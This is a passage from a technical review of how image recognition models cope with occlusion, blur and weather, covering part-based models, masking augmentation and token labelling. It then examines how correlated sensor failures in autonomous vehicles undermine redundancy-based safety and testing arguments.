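| Faster R-CNN | 98.0 | 27.0 | 24.6 |
| CompositionalNet in proposed boxes, context weight 0 | 73.1 | 46.5 | 38.6 |
| CompositionalNet with corner voting, context weight 0 | 94.0 | 66.8 | 54.4 |
| CompositionalNet with corner voting, context weight 0.2 | 92.6 | 68.2 | 59.6 |
| CompositionalNet with corner voting, context weight 0.5 | 91.7 | 59.8 | 40.4 |

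The best CompositionalNet beat Faster R-CNN by 41 points under heavy artificial occlusion and 35 points under heavy real occlusion. Under heavy real occlusion, it led by 14 points over a Faster R-CNN trained with pasted occluders, which scored 45.6.

The second row shows the effect of misplaced boxes. Box proposals tend to enclose only the visible part of a covered object, so their centre is off and the model searches for every part in the wrong place. When the corners of the box were instead located using votes from the visible parts, the score rose by 16 to 21 points. The proposed boxes were too inaccurate for this model even on uncovered vehicles, but Faster R-CNN, which depends less on exact positions, did very well with them.

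An error in size has a similar effect. DeepVoting assumes that every vehicle has a standard size, and a separate network estimates how much to enlarge or shrink the image. For instance, a headlight votes for a wheel about 80 pixels away. If the estimate is 10% off, the vote lands 8 pixels from the right place, which is half a cell of the voting grid. If it is 50% off, the vote misses by two or three cells, and so do the votes of other cues at that distance. The estimate was within 10% in more than three-quarters of the test images, and supplying the true size raised the score on uncovered vehicles only from 72.0 to 74.5. Occlusion could make size harder to estimate, and the size network's errors would then lower the score more.

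An unfamiliar viewpoint moves all the parts relative to one another. CompositionalNets learn four templates for each class, which for cars, buses and bicycles roughly correspond to different viewing directions. A car photographed from directly above might match none of them, even if its parts are clearly visible. Kortylewski and colleagues did not test viewpoints missing from the training data, but Ghiasi and Fowlkes report a related failure, in which part models that did well on faces photographed under controlled conditions did poorly on tilted faces. They addressed this by searching through rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, but this approach only works for changes the designer anticipated.

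Poor image quality can weaken every part detector at once, as their face model also showed. With all 68 landmarks, it performed poorly on faces less than 150 pixels tall because the details were too small. The researchers added a coarser version that looks for whole parts at half the resolution. This is a useful backup because it relies on different evidence, whereas extra landmarks of the same kind would have failed along with the original ones.

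Blur and bad weather probably act in the same way, because they degrade the features that all the local detectors use. The evidence is indirect. In van Woerden and colleagues' tests, snow-like dots reduced an ordinary CNN's performance much more than a sliding edge did. Dots leave few regions intact, so in a CompositionalNet the occluder model might fit better than the object model at nearly every position, which would give all classes nearly the same score.

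### Surroundings as help and as a shared cause

A half-hidden car is easier to recognise when the road is visible, and an object's surroundings often remain visible when the object does not. But a detector that relies on the surroundings can fail even when enough of the object is visible to recognise it.

When 60–80% of the vehicle was covered, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 46.3 to 27.0 as the share of the surroundings that was covered rose from under 20% to 40–60%. Over the same range, the score of a CompositionalNet with a context weight of 0.2 fell only from 71.5 to 68.2.

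Surroundings can also produce false detections. A detector has to accept weak evidence to find a heavily occluded car, so it may report an aeroplane from blue sky alone. Reducing the context weight from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the score under heavy real occlusion from 40.4 to 59.6, but removing context lowered it to 54.4. On unoccluded vehicles, the model did best without context. The best weight therefore depends on how much of the object is visible, which a designer can't know in advance.

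King and colleagues tested whether context helps detectors recognise ten grocery items in photographs where they are partly hidden in a cupboard, on a counter or in a refrigerator. One method trains a separate YOLO detector for each kind of scene and uses another network to choose between them. It raised recall, the share of items the system finds and names correctly, from 70.3% to 85.5%. But precision fell for three of the ten items, including cartons of orange juice, for which it dropped from 72.7% to 62.5%. If the network that chooses the detector misidentified the scene, it would also select the wrong detector for every item in the picture.

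The gain in recall may be partly due to a change in the test items. The baseline's 68.2% recall for cans of chowder corresponds to 15 out of 22. The new method's 82.4% corresponds to 14 out of 17, and no whole number out of 22 gives that figure. The researchers left out scenes with too few photographs, which may explain the different totals.

Their other method keeps a single detector and multiplies its score for each item by how often that item occurs in the scene. This raised recall only to 71.0%. Because no can of chowder appeared in the refrigerator in this dataset, the method would also give a can of chowder there a score of zero, even if the can were in full view and the detector had scored it at 99%. All the photographs came from one home, so the test could not show how often this would happen in a home that stores items in different places.

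## Training each image region to work without the others

Instead of building in part detectors, a designer can keep an ordinary network and change its training, so that it learns to recognise a cow from its legs or its back as well as from its face. There are three ways to do this:

- Hide some regions of each training image, so that the network has to classify the image from the rest.
- Give each region its own target, so that the network has to produce an answer at every position.
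- Cut the connections between regions, so that each region's answer depends only on its own pixels.

Write x for an image, y for its label, and H(prediction, target) for cross-entropy, which is small when the prediction gives the target a high probability. Hiding minimises

average over random sets S of H(f(x_S), y)

where x_S is the image with only the regions in S visible. Separate targets add a term for each of the N regions:

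H(f(x), y) + β × (1/N) Σᵢ H(fᵢ(x), yᵢ)

Here fᵢ(x) is the network's answer at region i, yᵢ is that region's target, and β sets how much the extra term counts.

A low hiding loss means that the network can usually classify an image from the sets of regions left visible during training, but not necessarily from a single region. Suppose training divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid and hides each cell half of the time. Only about 1% of the training images then show fewer than four cells, so a network that needs four visible cells can still reach a low loss.

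A low loss on separate targets means the network gives the right answer at every position. But fᵢ(x) depends on the whole image, so all N answers may be based on the cow's face. A branch in front of the face could make all of them wrong.

Cutting the connections between regions replaces fᵢ(x) with fᵢ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is region i alone. BagNet does this with small receptive fields. Covering one region then can't change the outputs for the others, but a single region may not contain enough evidence. The regions also still share weights, so blur can make them all fail together.

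Isolating image regions lowers accuracy in transformers too. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) restricted a small vision transformer so that each patch could exchange information only with others in the same small window. Restricting four layers lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 72.3% to 71.7%, but information could still cross the image in the remaining layers. Restricting every layer lowered accuracy to 63.9%.

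Blocking only the training signal between parts of a network doesn't isolate them. In *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, Römer and Dickscheid (2026) divided a video transformer into blocks of consecutive layers and trained each block on its own loss. No error signal passed between blocks, but features did, and information from different patches seemed to mix even earlier than under ordinary training.

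### Dropout and masks

Hiding image regions grew out of dropout, an older method introduced in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Dropout switches off a random half of the network's feature detectors for each training example to prevent co-adaptation, in which a detector is useful only together with several specific others. Learner collusion in ensembles, where members rely on each other to cancel their errors, is a similar problem. Randomly removing members during training would discourage it, because a member's partner would often be missing. The paper also presents dropout as a computationally efficient way to average many models, since each random selection of detectors is in effect a different network that shares weights with the rest.

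Dropout prepares a network for missing units, but a van in front of a pedestrian removes the evidence for many units at once. Neighbouring units in a convolutional layer also respond to overlapping pixels, so when training switches off one of them, the others still carry much of the same information. Other methods therefore hide whole areas of the image:

- Cutout blanks out a square at a random position.
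- Hide-and-Seek divides the image into a grid and hides each cell with a fixed probability.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from a second training image over the first and, as Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain in *MixPro*, mixes the two labels by area. If 70% of the pixels come from a photo of a cow and 30% from a photo of a car, the label is 70% cow and 30% car.
- Masked pretraining uses no labels. It hides most of the image or video and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden patches from the visible ones.

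The size and number of masks matter because a mask has to cover the region the network relies on. In an image 224 pixels wide, one Cutout square of 56 pixels covers any given spot away from the edges in only about 6% of training images, so training would rarely penalize a network for relying only on faces. With six squares of 84 pixels, at least one covers that spot in about 60% of images.

Masked pretraining has a different loss from the other three methods. In Römer and Dickscheid's video experiments, which hid 90% of the patches, it was

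average over hidden patches i of (predicted pixelsᵢ − true pixelsᵢ)²

To reconstruct a hidden wheel, the network has to use the rest of the car. The method therefore trains the network to predict each region from the others, which is almost the opposite of making the regions independent. It can still help with occlusion, because the network learns to extract a lot of information from a few visible patches.

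### Why hiding did not improve ordinary accuracy

Cutout improved accuracy on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, but early attempts to improve ImageNet classification by hiding regions of the training images failed. One explanation was that hiding regions helps models recognize covered objects, while ImageNet's test photographs mostly show objects in full view.

Fong and Vedaldi (2019), in *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, found another cause in how training grouped images into batches, the sets of examples a network processes before each weight update. The usual method put each image into a batch once, either covered or clear. ResNet-50 trained this way did worse in nearly every setting than when trained only on clear images, even when half of the images stayed clear. Accuracy rose when Fong and Vedaldi put a clear and a covered copy of each image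 into the same batch.

| Copies of each image in a batch | ResNet-50's accuracy on clear images |
|---|---|
| One, clear | 76.40% |
| Two identical, both clear | 76.40% |
| Two identical, one covered by Hide-and-Seek | 77.02% |
| Two identical, one covered by Cutout | 77.25% |
| Two cropped differently, both clear | 77.27% |
| Two cropped differently, each covered half of the time | 77.50% |
| Four cropped differently, all clear | 77.71% |
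| Four cropped differently, all covered | 77.75% |
| Four cropped differently, each covered half of the time | 77.82% |

Repeating an image unchanged did not improve accuracy, so the gain over the first two rows came from the covered copy. But the copy probably helped mainly because it differed from the original, rather than because part of it was covered. Two different uncovered crops did as well as a clear and a covered copy, and covering some of four different crops added only about 0.1 points, roughly the variation between runs. The copies also had to be in the same batch to help. Accuracy was 76.0% when Fong and Vedaldi spread four crops over separate batches, and they leave the reason open.

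The network in the second-to-last row trained only on covered images, with no clear copies, and still did better on complete photographs than an ordinarily trained network.

Three older networks gained less than 0.1 points from Hide-and-Seek, so the benefit also depends on the architecture. Every test image was clear, so these figures don't show whether the regions became better backups for one another.

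### How a few patches come to dominate

Vision transformers suit separate targets well, because they keep a token for each patch up to the last layer. Usually, however, the image-level loss applies only to an extra token, the class token, which gathers information from the patches through attention. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, argue that this arrangement favours a few patches. In simplified form, the class token's final content is

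z = Σᵢ πᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the information from patch i and πᵢ is the share of attention it receives. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, the gradient with respect to vᵢ is πᵢg. A patch with 20% of the attention therefore gets a training signal ten times as strong as a patch with 2%. The update to a patch's attention score also contains the factor πᵢ, so useful patches that already receive a lot of attention gain more of it faster.

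Dai and colleagues trained DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images, on ImageNet photographs. The class token attended mostly to details such as an animal's eyes or mouth. When the researchers used the patch features to name the object at every pixel, most errors fell on patches that received little attention, such as the wheels of a bus. Across patches, attention and the strength of the image-level training signal had a rank correlation of 0.925. The formula covers only the image-level signal, and DINOv2 also trains patches directly, so low-attention patches still learn.

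In DINOv2, a "student" network learns to match a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's own. The student gets an image with some patches masked and has to predict the teacher's output for each of those patches. The outputs are probabilities over a large set of categories that the networks develop themselves. CODI changes the target for each masked patch:

targetᵢ = 0.9 × teacher's output for patch i + 0.1 × teacher's output for the whole image

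The loss is the average cross-entropy between these targets and the student's predictions. Suppose one learned category corresponds to wheels and another to buses. For a patch on a bus's wheel, the teacher's output might be 90% wheel and 10% bus, while its output for the whole image is 10% wheel and 90% bus. The mixed target is then 82% wheel and 18% bus. The target for each masked patch is shifted towards "bus" in this way, however little attention the patch gets.

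CODI raised the score for identifying the object at each pixel by 2.1 to 4.8 points on Pascal VOC, a standard test, depending on network size. It improved whole-image classification by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. Most of the pixel-level gain came from low-attention patches, as intended.

In the smallest network, the Pascal VOC score was 68.3 without mixing, 73.1 with 10% mixing and 60.5 with 50%. Mixing also makes the targets less extreme, which can help by itself, so Dai and colleagues ran two controls in shorter training runs. The score was 61.4 without mixing, 62.9 with targets that were equally spread out but contained no image-level information, 62.1 with the output for a different image, and 65.2 with CODI. So less extreme targets explain perhaps 1.5 of the 3.8 points, and the rest seems to depend on information about the right image.

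To test redundancy, the researchers removed up to 90% of each image's patches at random and classified the image by comparing its features with those of labelled images. CODI beat DINOv2 at every level, and its lead grew as more patches were removed. The researchers conclude that CODI relies less on a small set of distinctive patches.

Random removal is a weak test of that conclusion, though. If five patches show a cat's eyes and mouth, removing half of all patches at random leaves at least one of the five in 97% of cases, but a branch in front of the face would remove all five. Covering the highest-attention patches would test the conclusion more directly.

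### Patches that carry the answer without seeing it

CODI's patches do not provide independent evidence of what is in the image, because each patch token exchanges information with the whole image through attention. CODI's loss even requires this exchange. The student never receives the pixels of a masked patch, so if it predicts "bus" there, the evidence must have come from elsewhere. CODI therefore makes more patch tokens encode the answer without necessarily drawing that answer from more regions of the image.

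Shi and colleagues scored each patch by how closely its final features matched the class token. In a vision transformer trained with ordinary labels, the top-scoring patch fell inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of images, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. Many background patches had features that indicated the object.

The researchers then removed patches from the input image, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Removing more than half of them this way did not reduce accuracy and in some cases raised it by about a point. Removing low-scoring patches reduced accuracy sharply. The background patches had copied the answer from the object, so they were useless as backups. Counting the patches that contain the answer would therefore greatly overstate the network's redundancy.

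This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' finding that the class token attends to eyes and mouths, because attention measures which patches the class token takes information from, while similarity measures which patches resemble it. A patch of sky can resemble the class token without having contributed anything to it.

Token labelling gives each patch a more specific target than the image's label. Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *All Tokens Matter*, used a trained CNN to produce an 18 × 18 map of class scores for every ImageNet photograph, and matched each transformer patch to its place on the map. Their loss is the separate-target formula above with β = 0.5.

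A transformer with 26 million weights reached 82.5% accuracy with ordinary labels, 83.0% when the researchers used a CNN's scores to make one better label per image, and 83.3% with token labels, which label each patch separately. Separate patch labels therefore added only 0.3 points. They also aren't independent, because the CNN that produces them may have large receptive fields, and its score for a patch of grass can reflect the cow beside it.

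### Background labels and ambiguous regions

A region that doesn't show the object still needs a training target, and giving it the object's label teaches a shortcut. In *Fully Attentional Networks with Self-emerging Token Labeling*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to label its own patches by applying the image's label to the class token and to the average of all patches. In a photo of a tench, a kind of fish, the transformer also gave the label "tench" to some patches that showed only a person or the lake. A second network trained on these labels might learn to recognise a tench by the person in the photo.

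The wrong labels tended to have confidence scores below 0.2, while the right ones mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers therefore added random noise that often changes a low-confidence label but rarely a high-confidence one. This raised accuracy by 0.3 points on distorted images and 1.0 on a set of difficult natural photographs. The gains are small, so either the wrong labels had done little damage or the noise removed only part of it.

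Hiding can have the same effect when a mask covers the whole object. If a distant pedestrian fills one cell of a 4 × 4 grid and training hides each cell independently half of the time, half of the masked images show only street but are still labeled "pedestrian". The share falls to a quarter for an object that fills two cells and to 1.6% for one that fills six. Hiding is therefore most likely to teach shortcuts about small objects.

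CutMix weights each photo's label by the share of the mixed image that the photo fills, regardless of what that part shows. If 30% of the mixed image comes from a car photo but contains only sky, the label is still 30% car. A later method, TransMix, weights the labels by the network's attention to each part. *MixPro* notes that attention is unreliable early in training, so its method starts closer to weighting by area and shifts towards attention as the network's predictions improve. One small transformer reached 79.8% accuracy on ImageNet with standard training, 80.7% with TransMix and 81.3% with *MixPro*. But attention favours patches that the network already uses, so it may be a poor guide to evidence the network has yet to learn.

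Even a region on the object can be ambiguous. A patch of white fur may belong to a dog, a rabbit or a rug, so a network that sees only that patch should assign each class a probability equal to its frequency among such patches. Training the network to be certain about such a patch would make it overconfident.

Ambiguous regions are also hard to combine. Suppose cows and sheep are equally common, and a patch of grass comes from a cow photo 70% of the time. A well-trained network then gives each grass patch a 70% probability of "cow". Suppose a photo has ten grass patches and one patch showing a sheep's face, which the network labels "sheep" with 99% probability. Averaging the eleven probabilities gives "sheep" only 36%. Adding their log-odds, which treats the patches as independent evidence, gives "sheep" about 2%. The ten grass patches should count as one piece of evidence because they share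 a cause, the grassy setting. Training regions separately doesn't remove this shared cause, so the aggregation rule has to account for it.

### From artificial masks to real obstacles

Most training masks are plain squares without the texture of a real obstacle. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) compared plain and textured obstacles on photographs of 196 car models. A network trained on clear images lost accuracy as grey areas covered more of the car, but it lost much more when the same kind of area contained vegetation or rubble. Smoke reduced accuracy less. Attention maps showed that the network focused on the visible parts of the car when the mask was grey, but often on the obstacle when it had texture.

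Their system, OASIC, therefore turns unfamiliar obstacles into familiar grey ones:

1. It compares the image's features with those of clear reference photos and marks areas that look out of place.
2. It paints those areas grey.
3. It estimates how much of the image is covered and selects a network trained for that amount.

Choosing among networks helps because no single network was best at every level of occlusion. A network trained on images with up to, say, 60% covered did best on test images with about 60% covered.

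Gijzen and colleagues scored each system by the area under its curve of accuracy against occlusion. OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a network trained on clear images and 18.5 points higher than one trained on images with pasted vegetation. So adding vegetation to the training images raised the score by only about 5 points.

OASIC depends on finding the obstacle. With rubble over 20% of the image, it ranked a covered pixel as more suspicious than an uncovered one 94% of the time. That fell to 58% when rubble covered 80% of the image and the car was the smaller part of the picture. Guessing would give 50%. A mistake in this step gives the classifier both a badly masked image and a wrong estimate of how much is covered. The vegetation, smoke and rubble were also cut-outs pasted onto clear photographs, so the same gains have yet to be shown on cars photographed behind real bushes.

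Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested real obstacles in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?* They took images of 23 kinds of object, mainly animals, from videos in which things pass in front of one another, and compared them with artificially covered versions of the clear images. The table shows the accuracy of ResNeXt-50, a CNN, with and without CutMix in its final training. More than half of the object is covered in every row except the first.

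| Cover | Without CutMix | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 78.5% |
| Real obstacles | 49.6% | 48.0% |
| Pasted objects | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| Black boxes | 57.4% | 55.6% |
| White boxes | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| Boxes of random noise | 51.4% | 55.0% |
| Boxes with a zebra pattern | 26.7% | 48.4% |

CutMix nearly doubled accuracy when zebra-patterned boxes covered part of the image, but it made no useful difference with real obstacles. With real obstacles, the networks trained with and without CutMix both kept 61% of their clear-image accuracy, and the drop from 49.6% without it to 48.0% with it may be noise. CutMix didn't help two transformers with real obstacles either, but developers commonly use it in the original training of such models, so there may have been little left to gain.

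Another method in the same study simulates occlusion by changing the network's internal features. It worked well in its original tests, which used the same artificial obstacles for training and testing. When Kassaw and colleagues used different ones, accuracy fell slightly with real obstacles and from 26.7% to 18.8% with zebra-patterned boxes. CompositionalNets, which were designed for occlusion and had worked well on vehicles, scored 32.1% with real obstacles, while the ordinary VGG-16 scored 43.0%.

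Kassaw and colleagues nevertheless consider artificial occlusion a reasonable way to rank models. Their statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the rankings under different covers were unrelated, but rankings can be related without agreeing closely. Artificial covers can separate a strong network from a weak one, but the CutMix result shows that they can be badly misleading about a training method. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) had already concluded that coping with uniform masks doesn't imply coping with real occlusion.

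Training with artificial occlusion can help when it resembles real occlusion. In Kortylewski and colleagues' tests, training with pasted objects helped an ordinary CNN recognise vehicles behind real obstacles. This shows that transfer from artificial to real occlusion is possible, but the tests involved only vehicles and few heavily covered examples, so they don't overturn the larger study's result.

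In a less encouraging example from lidar, *BlendCLIP* (2025) trained a classifier on computer models of objects after removing the points hidden from a sensor on one side. This alone brought small gains on one set of real scans and had limited effect elsewhere, apparently because the simulated gaps didn't match the real ones.

The shape of the cover matters as well as its texture. Kassaw and colleagues compared Swin, the best transformer in their study, with people on images of objects partly covered by solid boxes, lines or grids. With most of the object covered, Swin was almost as accurate as people when the cover was a solid box, but it fell about 9 points further behind when the same amount of cover formed lines or a grid. People could still recognise many of these objects, so enough of each was visible to identify it. Squares of 4 pixels or less also widened the gap between Swin and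 people more than larger squares did. Only five people took part in each comparison.

Training with large masks doesn't prepare a network for objects seen through a fence or a bare hedge. Large masks leave whole regions untouched, while a fence or hedge damages most regions, so the network has to combine fragments from many of them. Training each region to work alone could even be the wrong goal here, since no region has enough evidence by itself.

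### Blur, weather and new backgrounds

There is little reason to expect training with hidden regions to protect against blur or fog, because it teaches a network to use the regions that remain clean, and blur degrades every region. The training could still help indirectly if the network learns more features and some of them survive the blur. The experiments on hiding by Fong and Vedaldi, Kassaw and colleagues, and Gijzen and colleagues did not test this, because they used clear or covered images.

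Direct evidence on separate targets for each image region comes from Zhao, Yu and colleagues, who compared three sizes of transformer with and without self-made token labels. They tested the models on images distorted by noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, and on natural photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers.

| Network | Ordinary images | Distorted images | Difficult photographs | Art and drawings |
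|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 83.5% → 83.4% | 64.7% → 65.5% | 33.9% → 38.2% | 50.7% → 51.8% |
| Medium | 83.9% → 84.5% | 66.4% → 68.2% | 39.6% → 42.6% | 52.9% → 55.3% |
| Large | 84.3% → 84.7% | 68.3% → 68.8% | 41.8% → 46.1% | 53.2% → 56.6% |

Token labels helped on every shifted test set, but least on distorted images. The gain on distorted images may come largely from learning what a clean image would have shown, rather than from making regions work separately. The network that produced the labels received clean images, while the network trained on those labels received heavily altered versions. When both received heavily altered images, the small network scored 64.9% on distorted images, almost the same as without token labels.

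None of these test sets changes only the background. Photographing the same animals in new places would better test whether a network relies on the object. Training on regions could improve the result on that test, because covering a cow's face encourages the network to learn its legs. It could also make the result worse, because when the whole cow is covered, the network has only the grass to learn from.

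## Separate sensors and the evidence needed to rely on them

Separate sensors are the strongest candidates for independent failure because they measure different things. Networks that work from the same camera image all receive any defects in it, but a radar doesn't use that image.

A camera records visible light. Lidar times the return of its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark. Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog much better than light does. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the faults that affect each sensor.

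| Sensor | Copes well with | Has trouble with |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | fine detail, colours and markings | poor light, glare, fog, raindrops on the lens |
| Lidar | darkness | fog, rain, snow, surfaces that absorb the laser, other cars' lidar |
| Radar | darkness, fog | reflections that create ghost objects, other cars' radar, dirt on its cover |

The weaknesses differ, but they overlap. Fog affects both camera and lidar, and dirt can cover any of the three.

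### One fused picture or separate channels

In early fusion, a designer feeds the data from all the sensors into one network. The designer can instead give each sensor, or group of sensors, its own channel that produces a complete picture of the road, and then combine the channels' outputs.

Early fusion can combine evidence that is too weak to act on from any one sensor. Suppose the odds of a pedestrian start even, and the car brakes when they reach 8 to 1. The camera's evidence favours a pedestrian by 3 to 1, and so does the lidar's. Neither is enough on its own to make the car brake. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, they multiply to 9 to 1, and a fused system brakes.

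The drawback of fusion is that a network trained on all the sensors may need all of them. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, asks what happens to a fused system when mud covers the front camera or metal plates on the road confuse the radar. (Weast worked at Intel, which then owned Mobileye, which sells an alternative to fused systems.) The problem resembles learner collusion, in which ensemble members trained together work badly when one is missing. Researchers have designed fusion networks to tolerate degraded or missing sensors, but Possenti and colleagues point out that such networks mask a fault without identifying the faulty sensor.

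Mobileye's web page *True Redundancy* describes the separate-channel design. The company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone, and its product combines the two systems. Each channel has to detect everything that matters. If the camera only classified objects and the radar only located them, neither could replace the other. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, likewise leave sensors that split tasks this way out of their analysis of redundancy.

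Separate channels also allow separate testing, which could save an enormous amount of driving if the channels fail independently.

### A bound that does not assume full independence

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua give the best-developed version of this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and want dangerous sensing errors to be a thousand times rarer, at 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing a complete system to that level would take more than a billion hours of driving, which they equate to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

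They propose three subsystems that use different technologies and decide by majority. They count two kinds of error separately: a miss, where a subsystem judges a dangerous situation safe, and a ghost, where it judges a safe situation dangerous. For each pair of subsystems they assume

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(one misses) × P(the other misses)

With c = 1, two subsystems miss together no more often than they would if they were independent. The assumption sets only an upper limit on joint misses, and having fewer of them does no harm.

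The majority misses only if at least two subsystems miss. There are three pairs, and if each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each pair misses together with probability at most cp². Adding the three gives

P(majority misses) ≤ 3cp²

The same bound holds for ghosts, so the total error rate is at most 6cp². With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, the majority misses at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, and the total stays below 10⁻⁹. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough to test each subsystem, instead of a billion.

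The argument still works if c is moderate. Because the bound contains p squared, subsystems need to be only ten times more reliable to offset a c of 100. But the formula doesn't limit c to moderate values. For equally reliable subsystems with an error correlation of ρ, the joint failure formula gives c ≈ 1 + ρ/p, so at the table's p of 10⁻⁵, even a small correlation makes c large.

| Error correlation | c | Majority misses per hour, at most | Guaranteed improvement on one subsystem |
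|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 33,000-fold |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3,000-fold |
| 0.01 | about 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 33-fold |
| 0.25 | about 25,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3-fold |

For this p, the bound meets the 10⁻⁹ target for misses and ghosts together only if c is below about 1.7, which means a correlation below about 7 in a million.

### Does fog make camera and lidar fail together?

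Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption by looking at how each sensor fails. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while metal objects can cause errors in radar but rarely in a camera. Camera and lidar are a harder case, because fog, heavy rain and snow affect both. They argue that the camera then misses objects, while the lidar picks up reflections from droplets in the air and detects objects that aren't there, called ghosts. Since the analysis counts misses and ghosts separately, fog need not produce joint misses. The ghosts also make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary emergency stop is less dangerous.

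Fog weakens a lidar's true returns as well as adding false ones. Possenti and colleagues list shorter range and fewer points among its effects. Their fault simulation software multiplies the strength of a return from distance r by e^(−2σr), where σ measures the density of the fog and visibility is 3.912/σ. With 100 metres of visibility, a return from a pedestrian 50 metres away has only 2% of its strength in clear air. They use the formula to grade simulated fog, not to predict the range of a real lidar, but it shows how a lidar could miss the same distant pedestrian as the camera. The camera and lidar would then outvote a radar that had detected the pedestrian.

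A shared condition such as fog can make c large even if it doesn't blind both sensors at the same moments. Suppose each sensor misses with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, and half of those misses come from dense fog, which occurs in one hour in a thousand. In a foggy hour, each sensor misses with probability 0.005. Even if their misses within the fog are independent, the joint rate is at least 0.001 × 0.005², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is 250 times the rate under full independence and 25 times the safety target. Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty applies here too, with foggy hours as the hard inputs.

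It also matters whether ghosts count as dangerous. Weast treats them mainly as a comfort problem, because unnecessary braking causes no crash if other drivers keep their distance, though he adds that people often follow too closely. It seems safer to count hard braking at speed as a danger, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do.

### Five views of one digit

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether giving networks different inputs makes their errors less correlated. They rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five fixed angles and flattened each view into a picture. They then trained five networks, one on each angle.

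The networks' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for five networks that read letters from the same image. Individually, the networks were right 70% to 82% of the time, and their combined answer was right 89% of the time. Combining the letter networks' answers improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a single network.

The errors were still far from independent. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% expected from independent networks with the same accuracies. Some of the difficulty comes from the digit rather than the view, since a badly written 4 is hard to read from every angle. Penalising shared mistakes during training did not help. The strongest penalty lowered the correlation to 0.15, but one network's accuracy fell to 17%, and the share of digits that at least three networks got right dropped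 from 81% to 22%.

The low correlation may also overstate the benefit of separate views, because these networks were much less accurate than the letter readers, and weak networks' mistakes are more scattered. Gottschalk and colleagues say the result does not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ more from one another than five views of one object do.

### Several cameras and one parked van

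The five views are closer to several cameras around an object than to a camera and a radar. Extra cameras help with occlusion only if they can see past the obstacle. Suppose the edge of a parked van is D metres ahead of a camera and a pedestrian stands d metres beyond it. Moving the camera b metres sideways shifts the edge of the hidden area, at the pedestrian's distance, by

b × d/D

If the van's edge is 10 metres away and the pedestrian is 2 metres beyond it, two cameras 1.5 metres apart on opposite sides of a car differ by only 30 centimetres in what they can see. If the van hides the pedestrian from one camera, it will usually hide most of the pedestrian from the other. A camera 10 metres to the side, perhaps on a lamp post, would see 2 metres more, which is probably enough to show the whole person. When mud covers a lens, the distance to the obstruction, D, is close to zero, so almost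 any second camera sees past it.

The formula applies equally to a lidar on the car's roof, and a metal van largely blocks radar as well. Combining different types of sensor therefore protects against darkness and some weather, but protection against obstacles comes from placing sensors in different positions. A car that carries all its sensors on its own body has many types of sensor, but they are all close together.

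Where no sensor can see, the car can still drive cautiously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose rules that require it to assume something may be moving behind whatever blocks the view, at any speed reasonable for the place. Slowing down helps because a car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop from 108 km/h but only 5 metres from 36 km/h, not counting reaction time.

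### How much testing independence would save

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much test data would be needed for Germany, where they estimate that human drivers cause at most one death per 250 million kilometres. On their most favourable assumptions, an automated car should be ten times safer than a human driver, and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk. That allows one fatal perception failure per 5 billion kilometres.

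If a system fails with probability p per kilometre, the chance of it driving N kilometres without failure is (1−p)ᴺ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. A test of N kilometres without failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/N per kilometre. Showing that the rate is below one failure per 5 billion kilometres would take 15 billion kilometres without failure. With one labelled frame every 10 metres, that is 1.5 trillion frames, which would cost at least €1.16 trillion to label, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

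If a system has two independent channels, either of which is enough, each may fail as often as once per 71,000 kilometres, because 71,000 squared is about 5 billion. To be 95% confident that both channels meet this rate, the testers need 261,000 kilometres for each channel, or 52 million frames in total.

A correlation of 0.01 removes most of this saving. The joint failure rate is then roughly 0.01 × p, so each channel can fail at most once per 50 million kilometres, and the total rises to 37 billion frames. Adding a third channel doesn't solve the problem, because three channels with correlations of 0.01 would need 5 billion frames, compared with 1.5 million if they were independent.

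Berk and colleagues made a similar calculation for three identical sensors with a majority vote and a target of one dangerous error per 10 million hours. The table shows how long each sensor would have to run without an error for the system to meet the target with 95% probability. The rows for correlations of 0.01 and 0.25 extend their model.

| Error correlation | Hours of testing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
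| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | about 570,000 |
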